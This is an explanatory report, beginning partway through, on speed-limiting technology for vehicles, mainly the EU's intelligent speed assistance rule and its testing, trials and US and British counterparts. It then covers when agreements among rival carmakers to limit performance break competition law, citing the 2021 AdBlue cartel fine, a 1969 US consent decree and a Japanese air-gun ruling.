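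Politics probably explains the timing. The conflict with state speed limits was as clear in 2016 as in 2025, but by 2025 a new administration had ordered agencies to remove regulations. The notice lists the withdrawal as a deregulatory action. No later federal proposal is known. American fleets can still limit the speed of their own trucks, but they can't make owner-drivers do the same.

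## What does the EU's intelligent speed assistance rule require, and does it limit speed?

Since July 2024, every new car, van, truck and bus sold in the EU has needed intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which detects the local speed limit and responds when the vehicle exceeds it. The vehicle can still go as fast as before, so the rule is not a performance cap. In most cars the response is a flashing symbol and a few seconds of sound, which the driver can ignore or switch off until the next start. Trials suggest that systems that hold the car back reduce speeding more than warnings do, but the rule lets carmakers use either. No known study has measured the rule's effect on crashes.

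### Which vehicles need ISA

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in all classes of car, bus, van and truck, including imports. The requirement applied to newly approved models from 6 July 2022 and to every new vehicle from 7 July 2024. Until then, makers could keep selling older models without ISA. Owners of existing cars don't have to add it. New cars replace only about 4 per cent of the EU's cars each year, so in 2026 most cars on European roads still have no system that meets the rule.

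ISA works at much lower speeds than the 180 and 250 km/h limits that carmakers adopted voluntarily. It has to respond from 20 km/h upwards, so it can warn a driver doing 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, notes that a pedestrian or cyclist is five times as likely to survive a collision at 30 km/h as at 50 km/h. ISA can also warn truck drivers on slower roads, where their fixed limiters have no effect.

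### How the car works out the limit

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical details. Makers may choose their own technology, but the Commission considered the most reliable systems to be those that combine a camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps. The camera reads signs, including electronic ones. The satellite receiver locates the car on a map of speed limits, which helps where there is no sign or where a sign sets a limit without showing a number, as town entrance signs do in many countries. If a numbered sign and the map disagree, the sign takes precedence.

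The result is the "perceived speed limit", and the rest of the system acts on it whether or not it is right. When the car can't determine a limit, it must show the driver a special signal. It may display a guess, but only with a question mark beside the number.

Before a car is approved, a test laboratory checks that it can read speed limit signs. The laboratory selects at least three signs that state the limit as a number and are not on the car's map, to imitate temporary limits at roadworks. The car must display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The laboratory also tests the car on at least three signs that set or end a limit without stating a new number.

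It then drives the car for 400 km on public roads. Town streets, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the distance must be in darkness. The score is the share of the distance over which the car has the right limit:

score = (distance with the correct limit ÷ total distance with a known limit) × 100%

To pass, the car must be right for at least 90 per cent of the total distance and at least 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road. It can therefore be wrong for up to 40 km of the 400 km route. If the route includes 100 km of town streets, the car can be wrong for up to 20 km of them, where mistakes matter most to pedestrians.

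The test conditions also make it easier for the car to pass. The signs must be undamaged, correctly placed and visible for at least a second, and the test excludes fog, heavy rain and snow. The car also doesn't have to recognise limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or a trailer. The French motorway limit falls from 130 km/h to 110 in rain, for example, but still displaying 130 doesn't count as an error. The laboratory, the approval authority and the maker agree on an outline of the route beforehand, which lets the maker check its maps of those roads.

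The Commission chose this standard because it did not want to require a system that understood signs better than an average human driver. It described ISA as a "best-effort" aid that leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. Manufacturers must keep the system this reliable for 14 years. They must offer free updates for the first seven, including map updates at least once a year. After that they may charge, and the maps of owners who don't pay will become increasingly outdated.

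### What the car does when the driver is speeding

A maker can meet the rule in any of four ways. Three of them warn the driver and one reduces power.

| Response | When it starts | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then a sound | Symbol within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound stops within 5 seconds |
| Flashing symbol, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Symbol within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal stops within 12 seconds |
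| Pedal that pushes back, with no symbol or sound | Within 1.5 seconds | Stops within 20 seconds |
| Reduced engine power | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it |

In the first two, the sound or pedal warning starts after six seconds if the car is just above the limit, five seconds at 10 per cent over, four at 20 per cent and three at 30 per cent. A driver who holds 60 km/h in a 50 zone sees the symbol flash almost at once and hears a sound after four seconds, by which time the car has travelled 67 metres. The sound ends no more than five seconds later, and the car need not warn again as long as the driver keeps the same speed and the limit does not fall. The Commission wrote the time limits to avoid annoying drivers, but they also let a driver who wants to speed do so with only a brief warning.

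The driver feels the pedal warnings underfoot, so there is no need to look at anything or listen for a sound among the car's other alerts. A small motor makes the accelerator harder to press, or shakes it, so that continuing to speed takes deliberate effort.

The fourth option, which the regulation calls a speed control function, comes closest to a limiter. The system cuts power to the wheels until the vehicle settles at the perceived limit or up to 5 km/h below it. In cars and vans, it may also use the ordinary brakes. It must not slow the vehicle by more than 3 metres per second squared (about 11 km/h each second), which is firm but well short of emergency braking.

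### Why the car can still go as fast as before

Even in a car with the speed control function, the driver can exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator harder. The manufacturer must not require the driver to floor the pedal, although drivers can choose that stricter setting. After an override, the system does not intervene again until the car is back at or below the limit, the limit drops, or the driver lifts off the accelerator for more than six seconds.

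As a condition of approval, the European Parliament and Council require that ISA not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. A carmaker that sold a car unable to exceed the local speed limit would therefore break the rule. Truck drivers, by contrast, can't override their speed limiters.

Drivers can also turn the whole system off, or keep the display and turn off the warnings. Lawmakers allowed this because bad weather, conflicting markings at roadworks, or missing or misleading signs could cause false warnings. ISA comes back on each time the vehicle starts, so drivers can't turn it off permanently through the normal controls. But a manufacturer may let the system stay off through a brief stop if the driver's door has not opened.

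The rule thus requires ISA to be on by default at the start of each trip, but lets the driver switch it off. Defaults can influence people a good deal when changing them takes effort. A driver who makes two trips a day and never wants ISA has to switch it off about 730 times a year.

The manufacturer decides how much effort it takes to switch ISA off. The same regulation requires a sequence of actions to switch off automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping, but it sets no such minimum for ISA. The Commission's technical rules add only that switching ISA back on may not take more steps than switching it off. A single button on the steering wheel is therefore legal. If each press takes a second, 730 presses a year take the driver about 12 minutes.

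The European Commission also barred ISA systems from continuously recording speeding, and from storing or transmitting data on particular incidents beyond what the system needs to work or other EU vehicle law requires. This protects privacy and probably made the rule easier to accept, but it gives the police no new evidence, so a driver who ignores every warning is no more likely to be fined than before.

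Drivers can legally turn ISA off whenever they like, so they have less reason to tamper with it than hauliers have to tamper with a truck limiter. Manufacturers must still protect the system against simple tampering, and inspectors can check the failure light and, in some cars, the software.

### How a warning sound became enough

The Commission's first proposal, in May 2018, defined ISA by feedback through the accelerator pedal. Drivers would have felt the pedal resist at the speed limit but could still have pressed through it. The 2019 law kept pedal feedback as one option and allowed "dedicated, appropriate and effective feedback" as an alternative. It left the question of sounds and symbols to the technical rules, which the Commission adopted in June 2021.

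The carmakers' association ACEA had argued that the technology was not ready because ISA gave too many false warnings, road signs differed between countries, and digital maps lacked many speed limits. It preferred to begin with a display showing the driver the current limit.

In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021), the safety council ETSC instead favored systems that cut engine power, which several cars had offered since 2015 and which it considered the most effective and best liked. It blamed "strong and sustained industry pressure" for a sound-only option that no research supported. (The final text also requires a flashing symbol.) The council worried that drivers find sounds annoying and so switch them off.

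The Drive's *The EU Still Wants to Control Your Speed via Satellite* (2026) describes the current rule as a "watered down" version of a full satellite-based speed governor. That exaggerates the original plan. The requirement did become weaker, but the original plan also let drivers speed by overriding the system with the pedal.

The Commission justified allowing several methods by saying that not every method suits every vehicle, and that those it allowed were comparably safe and effective. It had little evidence for the second claim. In the same document, it conceded that nobody could assess the methods in real driving until many equipped vehicles were on the road, which it expected by July 2024.

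Most makers chose to warn the driver. According to The Car Expert, a British consumer site, ISA in most cars usually doesn't stop the car from accelerating. Cost explains only part of this choice. A pedal that pushes back needs an extra motor, but a car with an electronic throttle can reduce power with little more than software. The likelier reason is that buyers will notice on a test drive if a car holds back, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. A maker that fitted the stronger system alone would risk losing sales, but requiring every maker to fit it would put none of them at a disadvantage.

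### What trials measured and what researchers forecast

The longest British trial of ISA used a system that reduced engine power but let drivers override it. The University of Leeds and the engineering firm MIRA lent 20 modified cars to 79 drivers for six months each. ISA was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last, so the researchers could compare the same people in the same cars. Speeding fell while the system was on and rose again after it went off. Drivers who were more inclined to speed overrode it more often.

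The researchers then used the recorded speeds to estimate that fitting ISA to every vehicle would reduce injury crashes by about 3 per cent if the system only gave information, 12 per cent if drivers could override it, and 29 per cent if they couldn't. These figures come from a model because 79 drivers have too few crashes to measure the effect directly, so the ranking of the three systems is more reliable than the exact percentages.

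In 2000 and 2001, researchers in Lund, Sweden, tested 284 vehicles with accelerator pedals that pushed back against the driver's foot. Drivers slowed down, their speeds varied less, and their journeys took about as long as before. This is good evidence for pedal feedback, though the drivers had agreed to take part and knew that researchers were recording them.

In 2022, New York City began a trial that fitted about 50 of its fleet vehicles with devices that prevented drivers from exceeding the local speed limit. The city reported that the vehicles kept within the limit 99 per cent of the time and that hard braking fell by 36 per cent. The drivers were city employees who could suspend the device only briefly, whereas a private motorist in Europe can leave ISA off for the whole journey.

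None of these trials tested a flashing symbol followed by a short sound, the combination that the EU allows and most makers use. The closest comparison is the British forecast for an information-only system, which is about a quarter of the forecast for a system that reduces power but lets the driver override it.

ETSC said in 2021 that intervening systems could reduce road deaths by 20 per cent. That estimate does not apply to systems that only beep. Under the power model that researchers use for truck speeds, which has an exponent of 3.6 for fatal crashes, average speeds would have to fall by about 6 per cent to reduce deaths that much, for example from 50 km/h to 47. That is possible if nearly every vehicle has the system and few drivers override it.

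The official forecast covers the whole package of safety systems in the 2019 law, which also includes emergency braking and lane-keeping. According to the safety council, the forecast in the study behind the law was that the package would save more than 25,000 lives and prevent 140,000 serious injuries by 2038. That averages about 1,560 lives a year over the 16 years from 2022, or about 8 per cent of current annual road deaths. ISA accounts for only part of this, and how much depends heavily on which type of ISA the researchers assumed.

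It is too early to test either forecast against road deaths. ETSC (2026) reports that 19,900 people died on EU roads in 2024, 2 per cent fewer than in 2023 and 12 per cent fewer than in 2019. Nearly all the vehicles involved would have been built before ISA became compulsory for every new vehicle, and the total also depends on traffic, policing and road design. A useful study would compare similar new cars with different forms of feedback, and would need data on whether ISA was on at the time of each crash.

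The European Commission required manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers travelled with ISA off and how often they overrode the limit, separately for each type of feedback. Approval authorities were to combine the figures and send them to the Commission, starting in July 2024 and then at least every six months for two years. The Commission gave itself until 31 December 2025 to assess the different feedback methods.

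No results from that exercise appear to have been published. The figures may also overstate how often drivers leave ISA on, because the Commission allowed manufacturers to use test fleets or owners who volunteered their data. People who agree to share their driving data are probably less likely than others to switch ISA off.

### Wrong limits and drivers who switch ISA off

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests vehicles for insurers. It measured the share of distance over which each car had the correct speed limit, as the EU test does, and whether the car had the correct limit each time the limit changed. InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites* (2026) gives the best and worst results.

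| Thatcham's result | Correct by distance | Correct at each change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best car | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The worst car would have passed the EU's overall threshold of 90 per cent, even though it showed the wrong limit at about one in four speed limit changes. The threshold is measured by distance, so a long stretch of motorway with a single limit can add many correct kilometres after just one correct reading. Drivers notice errors at the changes, because a wrong reading there triggers a false warning or fails to trigger a real one.

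Suppose the limit changes every 3 kilometres and a car takes 300 metres to register each change. It has the right limit for 90 per cent of the distance but is late every time. (The EU's road test also requires the car to adopt a new limit within a "reasonable distance", without giving a figure.)

Thatcham found cars making easily avoided errors, such as displaying limits of 5 and 100 mph, which are not normal limits on British public roads. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the centre, told Autonomous Vehicle International that software should filter out limits that a country doesn't use. If a car's adaptive cruise control follows the detected limit, a false reading may make the car brake or accelerate hard without warning.

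Thatcham's results do not show how accurate ISA is across Europe, because Thatcham drove on British roads. The EU rule does not apply there except in Northern Ireland, and carmakers may give less attention to British signs and maps. But the difference between the two measures comes from how they are calculated, and the approval test would have the same weakness in any country.

Euro NCAP's safety ratings for new cars did not reveal the problem either. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP had already assessed the systems in the cars that Thatcham tested. It had rated speed assistance in the 2024 MG ZS as "adequate". Its assessments include 60 miles of driving on mixed roads and further checks on a track. According to Auto Express, Euro NCAP has since changed its tests, partly to make drivers more willing to use such systems, and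 now checks on the road whether speed-limit information is accurate.

Thatcham believes that repeated errors make drivers lose confidence in ISA and switch it off. A survey by Which?, a British consumer organisation, suggests that errors aren't the main reason. Speed assistance was the safety feature that drivers were most likely to disable, ahead of lane-keeping assistance at 42 per cent. Most drivers who had disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it, whereas half of those who had disabled lane-keeping said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting.

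If that is right, better cameras and maps will persuade only some of these drivers to use ISA again, because people who think speed warnings are for others won't want accurate ones either. The survey also has limits. Someone who has disabled a feature once may still use it on most journeys, and drivers may not like to admit that they want to speed. The missing figure is the share of driving that people do with ISA off, which makers were meant to report.

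Richard Rowe, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield who studies drivers' use of ISA, says drivers' willingness to use the system is a key limit on how many crashes it can prevent. In *Intelligent speed assistance*, Rowe (2025) therefore encourages road safety professionals to persuade drivers to try it. Persuasion could help drivers who speed without noticing, but it is less likely to reach the committed speeders who overrode the system most in the British trial.

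### Proposals to change the rule

The Commission must report on the whole General Safety Regulation by 7 July 2027. It must specifically evaluate ISA's reliability, accuracy and error rate in real driving, and may then propose new legislation. The safety council has asked for more accurate and effective ISA as part of that review.

In December 2025 the Commission published the automotive omnibus, a package of changes meant to reduce the cost of vehicle rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would create a legal category for small electric cars, and the Commission says it "will endeavour to freeze new requirements for 10 years" for these cars. Its reasons are that cars have become too expensive for many households and that makers sell fewer small ones than in 2019.

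Under the freeze, these cars would still have to meet all the current safety rules, as ETSC acknowledges, so they would keep ISA. ETSC objects that they could miss any improved version of ISA until 2036, even though people will mostly drive them in towns. The category would include electric cars up to 4.2 metres long, which ETSC considers a substantial part of the market. The freeze is so far a statement of intent in the proposal's explanatory text, and a later Commission could abandon it.

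The safety council offered an alternative that would actually cap performance. It would support a category of small electric cars limited to 1.5 tonnes and 120 km/h, provided they met every future safety rule. Manufacturers would save money on engineering, and the lower top speed would matter little in cars meant for towns. The category would resemble Japan's kei class.

In the European Parliament, a joint committee of members from the environment, internal market and transport committees is handling the main proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The transport committee alone is handling the separate exemption of heavier electric vans from speed limiters.

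In July 2026, the Daily Mail reported that the Commission wanted ISA in cars sold after 2030 to reduce power automatically when the driver exceeded the speed limit. InsideEVs repeated the story but noted that the EU had no official plan to require this. With the accuracy Thatcham found, such a system would sometimes hold a car to a town limit on a fast road. An override would reduce the danger, but it would also make the system similar to the power-reducing option that makers can already choose.

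### Britain

Great Britain did not adopt the EU's requirement, although it applies in Northern Ireland. Cars sold in Great Britain still differ little from those sold in the EU. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* (RAC, 2024), RAC spokesman Rod Dennis said he would be surprised if makers left ISA out of British cars, because removing it would add to production costs. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* notes that most cars sold in the UK already use software designed for both markets.

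A large market's rule can therefore spread beyond its borders when building one version is cheaper than building two. The equipment spreads more easily than the default setting. According to The Drive, cars outside the EU often have ISA, but with the warning optional or disabled. Makers can change that setting for each market at almost no cost.

The British government's road safety strategy of January 2026 proposed a consultation on making 18 vehicle safety technologies compulsory in Great Britain, largely following the EU's list. The public may be less opposed than complaints about beeping cars suggest. In a March 2025 survey by the charity Brake, two-thirds of drivers said that ISA, emergency braking and drowsiness detection should be mandatory in new vehicles. Support for ISA alone could be lower, since the result covers all three together.

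### The United States

No American law requires ISA in all new cars. In 2023 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't make rules, recommended that the federal regulator require at least a warning system. It was responding to a crash near Las Vegas in which a speeding driver with a record of speeding offences killed eight other people.

California came closest to a mandate. The state consistently ranks among those with the most speed-related crashes (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2023, *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*). In January 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have prevented new cars from going more than 10 mph over the speed limit. He reduced this to a warning under pressure from opponents. The version that passed the legislature required new cars, starting with 2030 models, to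 give a single brief light and sound signal each time the driver went more than 10 mph over the limit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that vehicle safety standards are a federal matter, that a separate California rule would add to a patchwork of regulations, and that the federal regulator was already studying ISA. He objected more to who would make the rule than to the technology. The bill had already lost the part that would have restrained speed, just as the European proposal lost its compulsory pedal feedback.

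Some American jurisdictions require much stricter devices for a small number of drivers. The District of Columbia passed such a law in 2024. Virginia's, which took effect in July 2026, lets courts put people convicted of serious speeding offences on an ISA programme instead of suspending their licences. From 2029, Washington State will require the devices for certain drivers with suspensions for speeding or reckless driving. The devices locate the car by satellite and hold it at or near the local speed limit. Washington's law lets the driver override the device three times a month.

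These laws avoid the objection that defeated stronger ISA in Europe and California. A court or licensing authority imposes the device on a driver after an offence, so carmakers lose no sales and most voters will never have one. The laws also reach the people who would be the first to switch off a European system. But an offender may evade the device by driving a different car, as some do with the breath-test locks that American courts order after drink-driving convictions.

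## When is it illegal for rivals to agree on a limit?

Rivals can break competition law by agreeing to hold back a product's performance, even if they never discuss prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million for such an agreement on diesel exhaust cleaning. The US government had brought a similar case over pollution controls in 1969. A limit meant to prevent harm is easier to defend, but the law does not excuse it automatically. An industry that wants a limit is safest asking the government to impose one, and European competition law allows rivals to make that request together.

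### Why a limit can be a cartel

Competition law protects buyers' choice of products as well as low prices. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development. An agreement between carmakers to limit top speed can restrict competition in this way, because a buyer who wants a faster car can't get one from a rival that agreed to the same limit.

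An agreement can break Article 101 by its effect or by its object. A restriction "by object" is so likely to harm competition that the authority doesn't have to measure the harm. It also doesn't have to prove that the firms carried out their plan, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) explains. Article 101 also makes a prohibited agreement void, so one member can't sue another for breaking it.

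An agreement about advertising alone can be illegal. In a later case, according to a press report on Youboox, the Commission found that carmakers had agreed for more than 15 years not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were. It fined Volkswagen almost €128 million. So an agreement to limit declared engine power, like Japan's, could be a cartel under EU law even if the engines made more power than their makers stated.

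### What the German carmakers agreed

The 2021 case concerned selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a note by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, puts the share removed at 90 per cent. The car carries the liquid in a separate tank that the driver or a workshop has to refill.

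The European Commission's summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), describes a meeting on 25 June 2009 at which Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe, holding enough for 10,000 km. For most makers this meant 8 to 10 litres, or 0.8 to 1.0 litre per 1,000 km. Small tanks saved weight and space.

The three companies knew that, in some real driving conditions, using more AdBlue would let them remove more nitrogen oxides than the law required. But a car that used 50 per cent more AdBlue would empty a 10-litre tank in about 6,700 km, so a maker that wanted cleaner exhaust had to fit a bigger tank or ask customers to refill more often. The companies also signalled to each other that they would not aim to do better than the legal standard, and they exchanged figures on tank sizes, ranges and expected consumption.

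The carmakers never carried out the plan for uniform tanks. Actual tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they accepted that they could not agree on one size. The Commission treated that meeting as the end of the infringement.

### Why the Commission called it a cartel

In its announcement, reprinted in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), the Commission argued that the companies had removed uncertainty about each other's plans, so each could stay at the legal minimum without worrying that a rival would sell a cleaner car. It held that this was a restriction by object because the companies had limited technical development.

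The European Commission's reasoning assumes that carmakers compete on clean exhaust. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that "polluting less is an important characteristic of any car" (The Brussels Times, *EU fines Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for collusion*). That is debatable for nitrogen oxides, which mostly harm people outside the car and which a buyer can't see on a test drive. Customers more clearly care about how far a car can go between refills of exhaust-cleaning fluid, and the companies had coordinated that too.

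In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW's press officer Rebstock maintains that the talks were meant to help the oil industry build a refilling network and had no influence on BMW's products. BMW fitted tanks well above the agreed size, with two in most of its vehicles, and the Commission's summary supports BMW on tank sizes. The talks could still have had an effect, since a maker can fit a large tank and choose not to clean exhaust beyond the legal standard.

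BMW also points out that the talks were not secret, because the makers had told the oil industry and their trade associations about their aims. The makers were held liable despite this openness.

The Commission's final case was narrower than its original one. In April 2019, the Commission had also accused the companies of delaying particulate filters for petrol cars. BMW set aside about €1.4 billion for a possible fine, then released about €1 billion of it after the Commission dropped most of the charges. All three companies admitted taking part and settled, so no court tested the Commission's reasoning.

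### The fines and Daimler's immunity

The Commission started from 16 per cent of each company's 2013 European sales of diesel cars with the system. It multiplied this by 5.27, the length of the infringement in years, and added another 16 per cent of sales as a deterrent. The total came to almost exactly one year's sales of the cars concerned:

0.16 × (5.27 + 1) ≈ 1.00

The European Commission then cut the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. In an earlier case, which FenderBender's *EU Probes VW, BMW, Daimler Over Alleged Emissions Collusion* (2018) mentions, truck makers had fixed prices as well as delayed cleaner engines. Each company got a further 10 per cent off for settling.

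| Company | Reduction for helping the investigation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100% | €0 |
| Volkswagen group | 45% | €502.4 million |
| BMW | None | €372.8 million |

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel first, in December 2015. Volkswagen came forward seven months later. BMW did not apply for leniency, because it thought the original allegations were exaggerated.

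Leniency makes an illegal limit harder to keep because the first member to report it pays no fine, while the others may owe hundreds of millions. Each member therefore has to worry that a rival will report the limit, as well as that a rival will exceed it.

### The American case of 1969

The US Justice Department had made a similar accusation half a century earlier, when it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the government had encouraged the makers to develop pollution controls together, but the suit accused them of using this cooperation to delay the controls, starting as early as 1953.

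The charge was that they had agreed to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents for it from others. Nader writes in *Smelly Business* that the Johnson administration brought the suit in 1968 after deciding against criminal charges. January 1969 is more likely. According to the court opinion in vLex's *United States v. Automobile*, the case has a 1969 docket number, and the two sides had negotiated for eight months when the proposed settlement became public on 11 September 1969.

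The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The court approved it on 29 October 1969, and the Supreme Court left it in place the next year. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

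These terms were meant to restore each company's fear that a rival would develop better equipment first. They also made it harder for the companies to jointly tell regulators that a stricter standard was impossible. The government and the companies later agreed to let the decree lapse, but in 1981 the court withdrew its approval because the Justice Department had not published the required explanation of how this would affect competition. The court modified the decree in 1982.

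The decree is weaker evidence of what the law forbids than a judgment would be, because no court ruled on whether the makers had conspired. But it shows that American officials were willing to treat restraint on technology as an antitrust offence long before the European decision.

### Does the law treat a limit on harm differently?

A speed cap is meant to limit a public harm, whereas the diesel agreement held back a public benefit, cleaner air. This difference is less clear in law than it sounds, because the same cap can be described as an agreement on minimum safety or on maximum speed, and buyers who want faster cars lose something under either description.

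EU law deals with such agreements mainly through an exemption in Article 101(3), which has four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave the firms competing on a substantial part of the product.

A speed cap could easily meet the last condition, since makers would still compete on price, comfort and acceleration. The other conditions are harder to meet because much of the safety benefit goes to people who did not buy the car, and Volvo adopted a limit alone, which suggests an agreement may not be necessary. The German makers would have had particular trouble justifying their 250 km/h limit because there is so little evidence that it saved lives. There is no known competition ruling on that limit.

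The Commission announced in 2018 that the German makers had discussed the maximum speeds at which convertible roofs and cruise control would work (Wired-Gov, *EC opens formal investigation into possible collusion*). It did not have enough evidence of anti-competitive conduct to investigate these talks further. Convertible roofs and cruise control are minor features, and the decision not to pursue the talks doesn't settle whether makers may agree on a car's top speed.

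American courts are less willing to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, holding that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Safety standards can still be lawful, but their supporters usually have to show that the standards help the market work, for example by giving buyers reliable information.

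### A Japanese court's ruling on a power limit

The closest case is a Japanese one about toy guns. Doshisha University's lecture notes on economic law (2007) quote at length from the Tokyo District Court's judgment of 9 April 1997. After a series of accidents and crimes in the mid-1980s, a manufacturers' cooperative limited the power of air guns for adults to 0.4 joules, which gives a 0.2-gram pellet a muzzle speed of about 63 metres per second. Guns that passed the cooperative's inspection carried its seal.

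Digicon, a company outside the cooperative, sold a gun without the seal and advertised it as the most powerful on the market. The cooperative asked wholesalers and shops to stop selling the gun, and Digicon sued.

The court accepted the limit itself. It found that the cooperative had two legitimate aims, to protect people and to avoid a broad new law that would damage the whole industry. It saw no special reason for choosing exactly 0.4 joules but thought some ceiling was reasonable. Most buyers wanted the most powerful gun they could get, so without a limit makers would probably have kept raising power until someone got hurt. This is very close to the argument for capping performance when companies compete.

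But the boycott was illegal. Many guns with the seal exceeded 0.4 joules, and some were more powerful than Digicon's. The cooperative rarely bought guns from shops to test them, and it had not measured Digicon's gun accurately before acting. Its real objection was that Digicon was not a member. The trade ministry had encouraged the inspection scheme, but the court found that the ministry had not told anyone to boycott outsiders, so the cooperative could not use the ministry's guidance as a defence.

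### Did Japan's Fair Trade Commission review the 280 PS limit?

There is no known record of Japan's Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, taking a position on the 280 PS limit. It could have done so under Article 8 of the Antimonopoly Act, which forbids a trade association to substantially restrict competition or unjustly restrict its members' activities (quoted in 中川, 2022, *経済法 第2回*).

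The 280 PS agreement would not have been exempt from the law just because it was informal. In a 1995 case against the Osaka Bus Association, the Fair Trade Commission held that a decision by any of an association's committees counts as the association's own if members understand that they should follow it.

The carmakers may have asked for advice even though there is no public record of it. A trade body can consult the Japan Fair Trade Commission in advance, and the commission normally does not publish general consultations, according to slides by one of its officials (2025). It publishes the question, the answer and the name of the firm or association only when someone uses the formal procedure.

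The 280 PS limit might well have been lawful under the reasoning of the air-gun judgment. Its stated aim was road safety, and JAMA is not known to have pressed dealers to refuse faster imports. The Fair Trade Commission's 1995 guidelines for trade associations also favour self-regulation that is voluntary, treats firms equally, does not unjustly harm customers and goes no further than its legitimate purpose requires.

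But the authority does not have to accept a safety argument. In 1996 it rejected one from a petrol dealers' association in Hiroshima, which had banned its members from waving flags to attract passing drivers. Traffic safety was part of the reason for the ban, but the authority found that the decisive motive was to stop dealers from competing for customers. If the carmakers kept the 280 PS limit mainly because it saved them money, as one account claims, their case would have been weaker in later years.

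### Lawful routes to a shared limit

Firms can join an open standard, get official approval for a code of conduct, or persuade the government to pass a law. Each route gives a different body the power to enforce the limit.

| Form of limit | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement that breaks competition law | Nobody in law | Nobody |
| Open voluntary standard | Firms that adopt it | The standard's organisers, for example by withdrawing a label |
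| Officially approved industry code in Japan | Firms that join | The trade body, which can impose penalties |
| Law | Every seller in the territory | The government and the courts |

On the day of the diesel decision, the Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter saying which other parts of their cooperation it would not pursue (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). The department accepted a standard filler neck for AdBlue, because drivers could then use any bottle or pump. It also accepted shared minimum quality requirements for parts, because each maker could still demand more. A lawful standard leaves companies free to do better than the minimum, and the carmakers had broken the law by agreeing not to.

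The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply this idea to sustainability agreements, which can have social as well as environmental aims. They offer a "soft safe harbour", meaning the Commission is unlikely to object to a sustainability standard that meets certain conditions. Any competitor must be able to take part in developing the standard, and nobody may force an outsider to comply. Members must be free to go further than the standard, must not exchange more sensitive information than it requires, and must give outsiders access to it. The standard must also avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality, unless the members' combined market share is 20 per cent or less.

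For a speed cap, going further would mean choosing a lower speed. Several small makers could perhaps agree on 180 km/h under these conditions. BMW, Mercedes and Audi would find it harder to agree on 250 km/h, because their joint share of large saloons is far above 20 per cent and some of their customers pay for higher speed. An agreement outside the safe harbour can still be legal, but its members have to defend it on its own facts. The guidelines' examples include pollution, workers' incomes and animal welfare. Nobody appears to have tested the guidelines on a speed cap.

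An open standard also does little to stop outsiders from selling faster products. Its organisers can withhold their label from those products, but if they press shops not to stock them, the standard could become illegal, as the air-gun makers found.

Official approval gives a trade body more power over its members. Japanese law allows industries to write codes on advertising and promotional gifts, which the Consumer Affairs Agency and the Fair Trade Commission must approve. Among other conditions, a code must not unfairly harm consumers or discriminate unjustly (National Federation of Fair Trade Councils, 2021). In May 2026 the Automobile Fair Trade Council, which runs the car trade's code, reported a penalty of 2 million yen against a dealer that had misdescribed the repair history of used cars. The dealer had ignored an earlier warning and a penalty of 1 million yen. These codes do not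 cover performance, so JAMA could not have used one to limit engine power.

A legislature can also exempt certain agreements from competition law. Japan does this for some cooperatives of small businesses, and the US Defense Production Act gives firms an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Without such an exemption, firms take a risk if they rely on encouragement from officials. Such encouragement did not protect the American carmakers in 1969 or the air-gun makers in 1997. EU law excuses firms only if the state left them no choice, not if a minister merely encouraged them.

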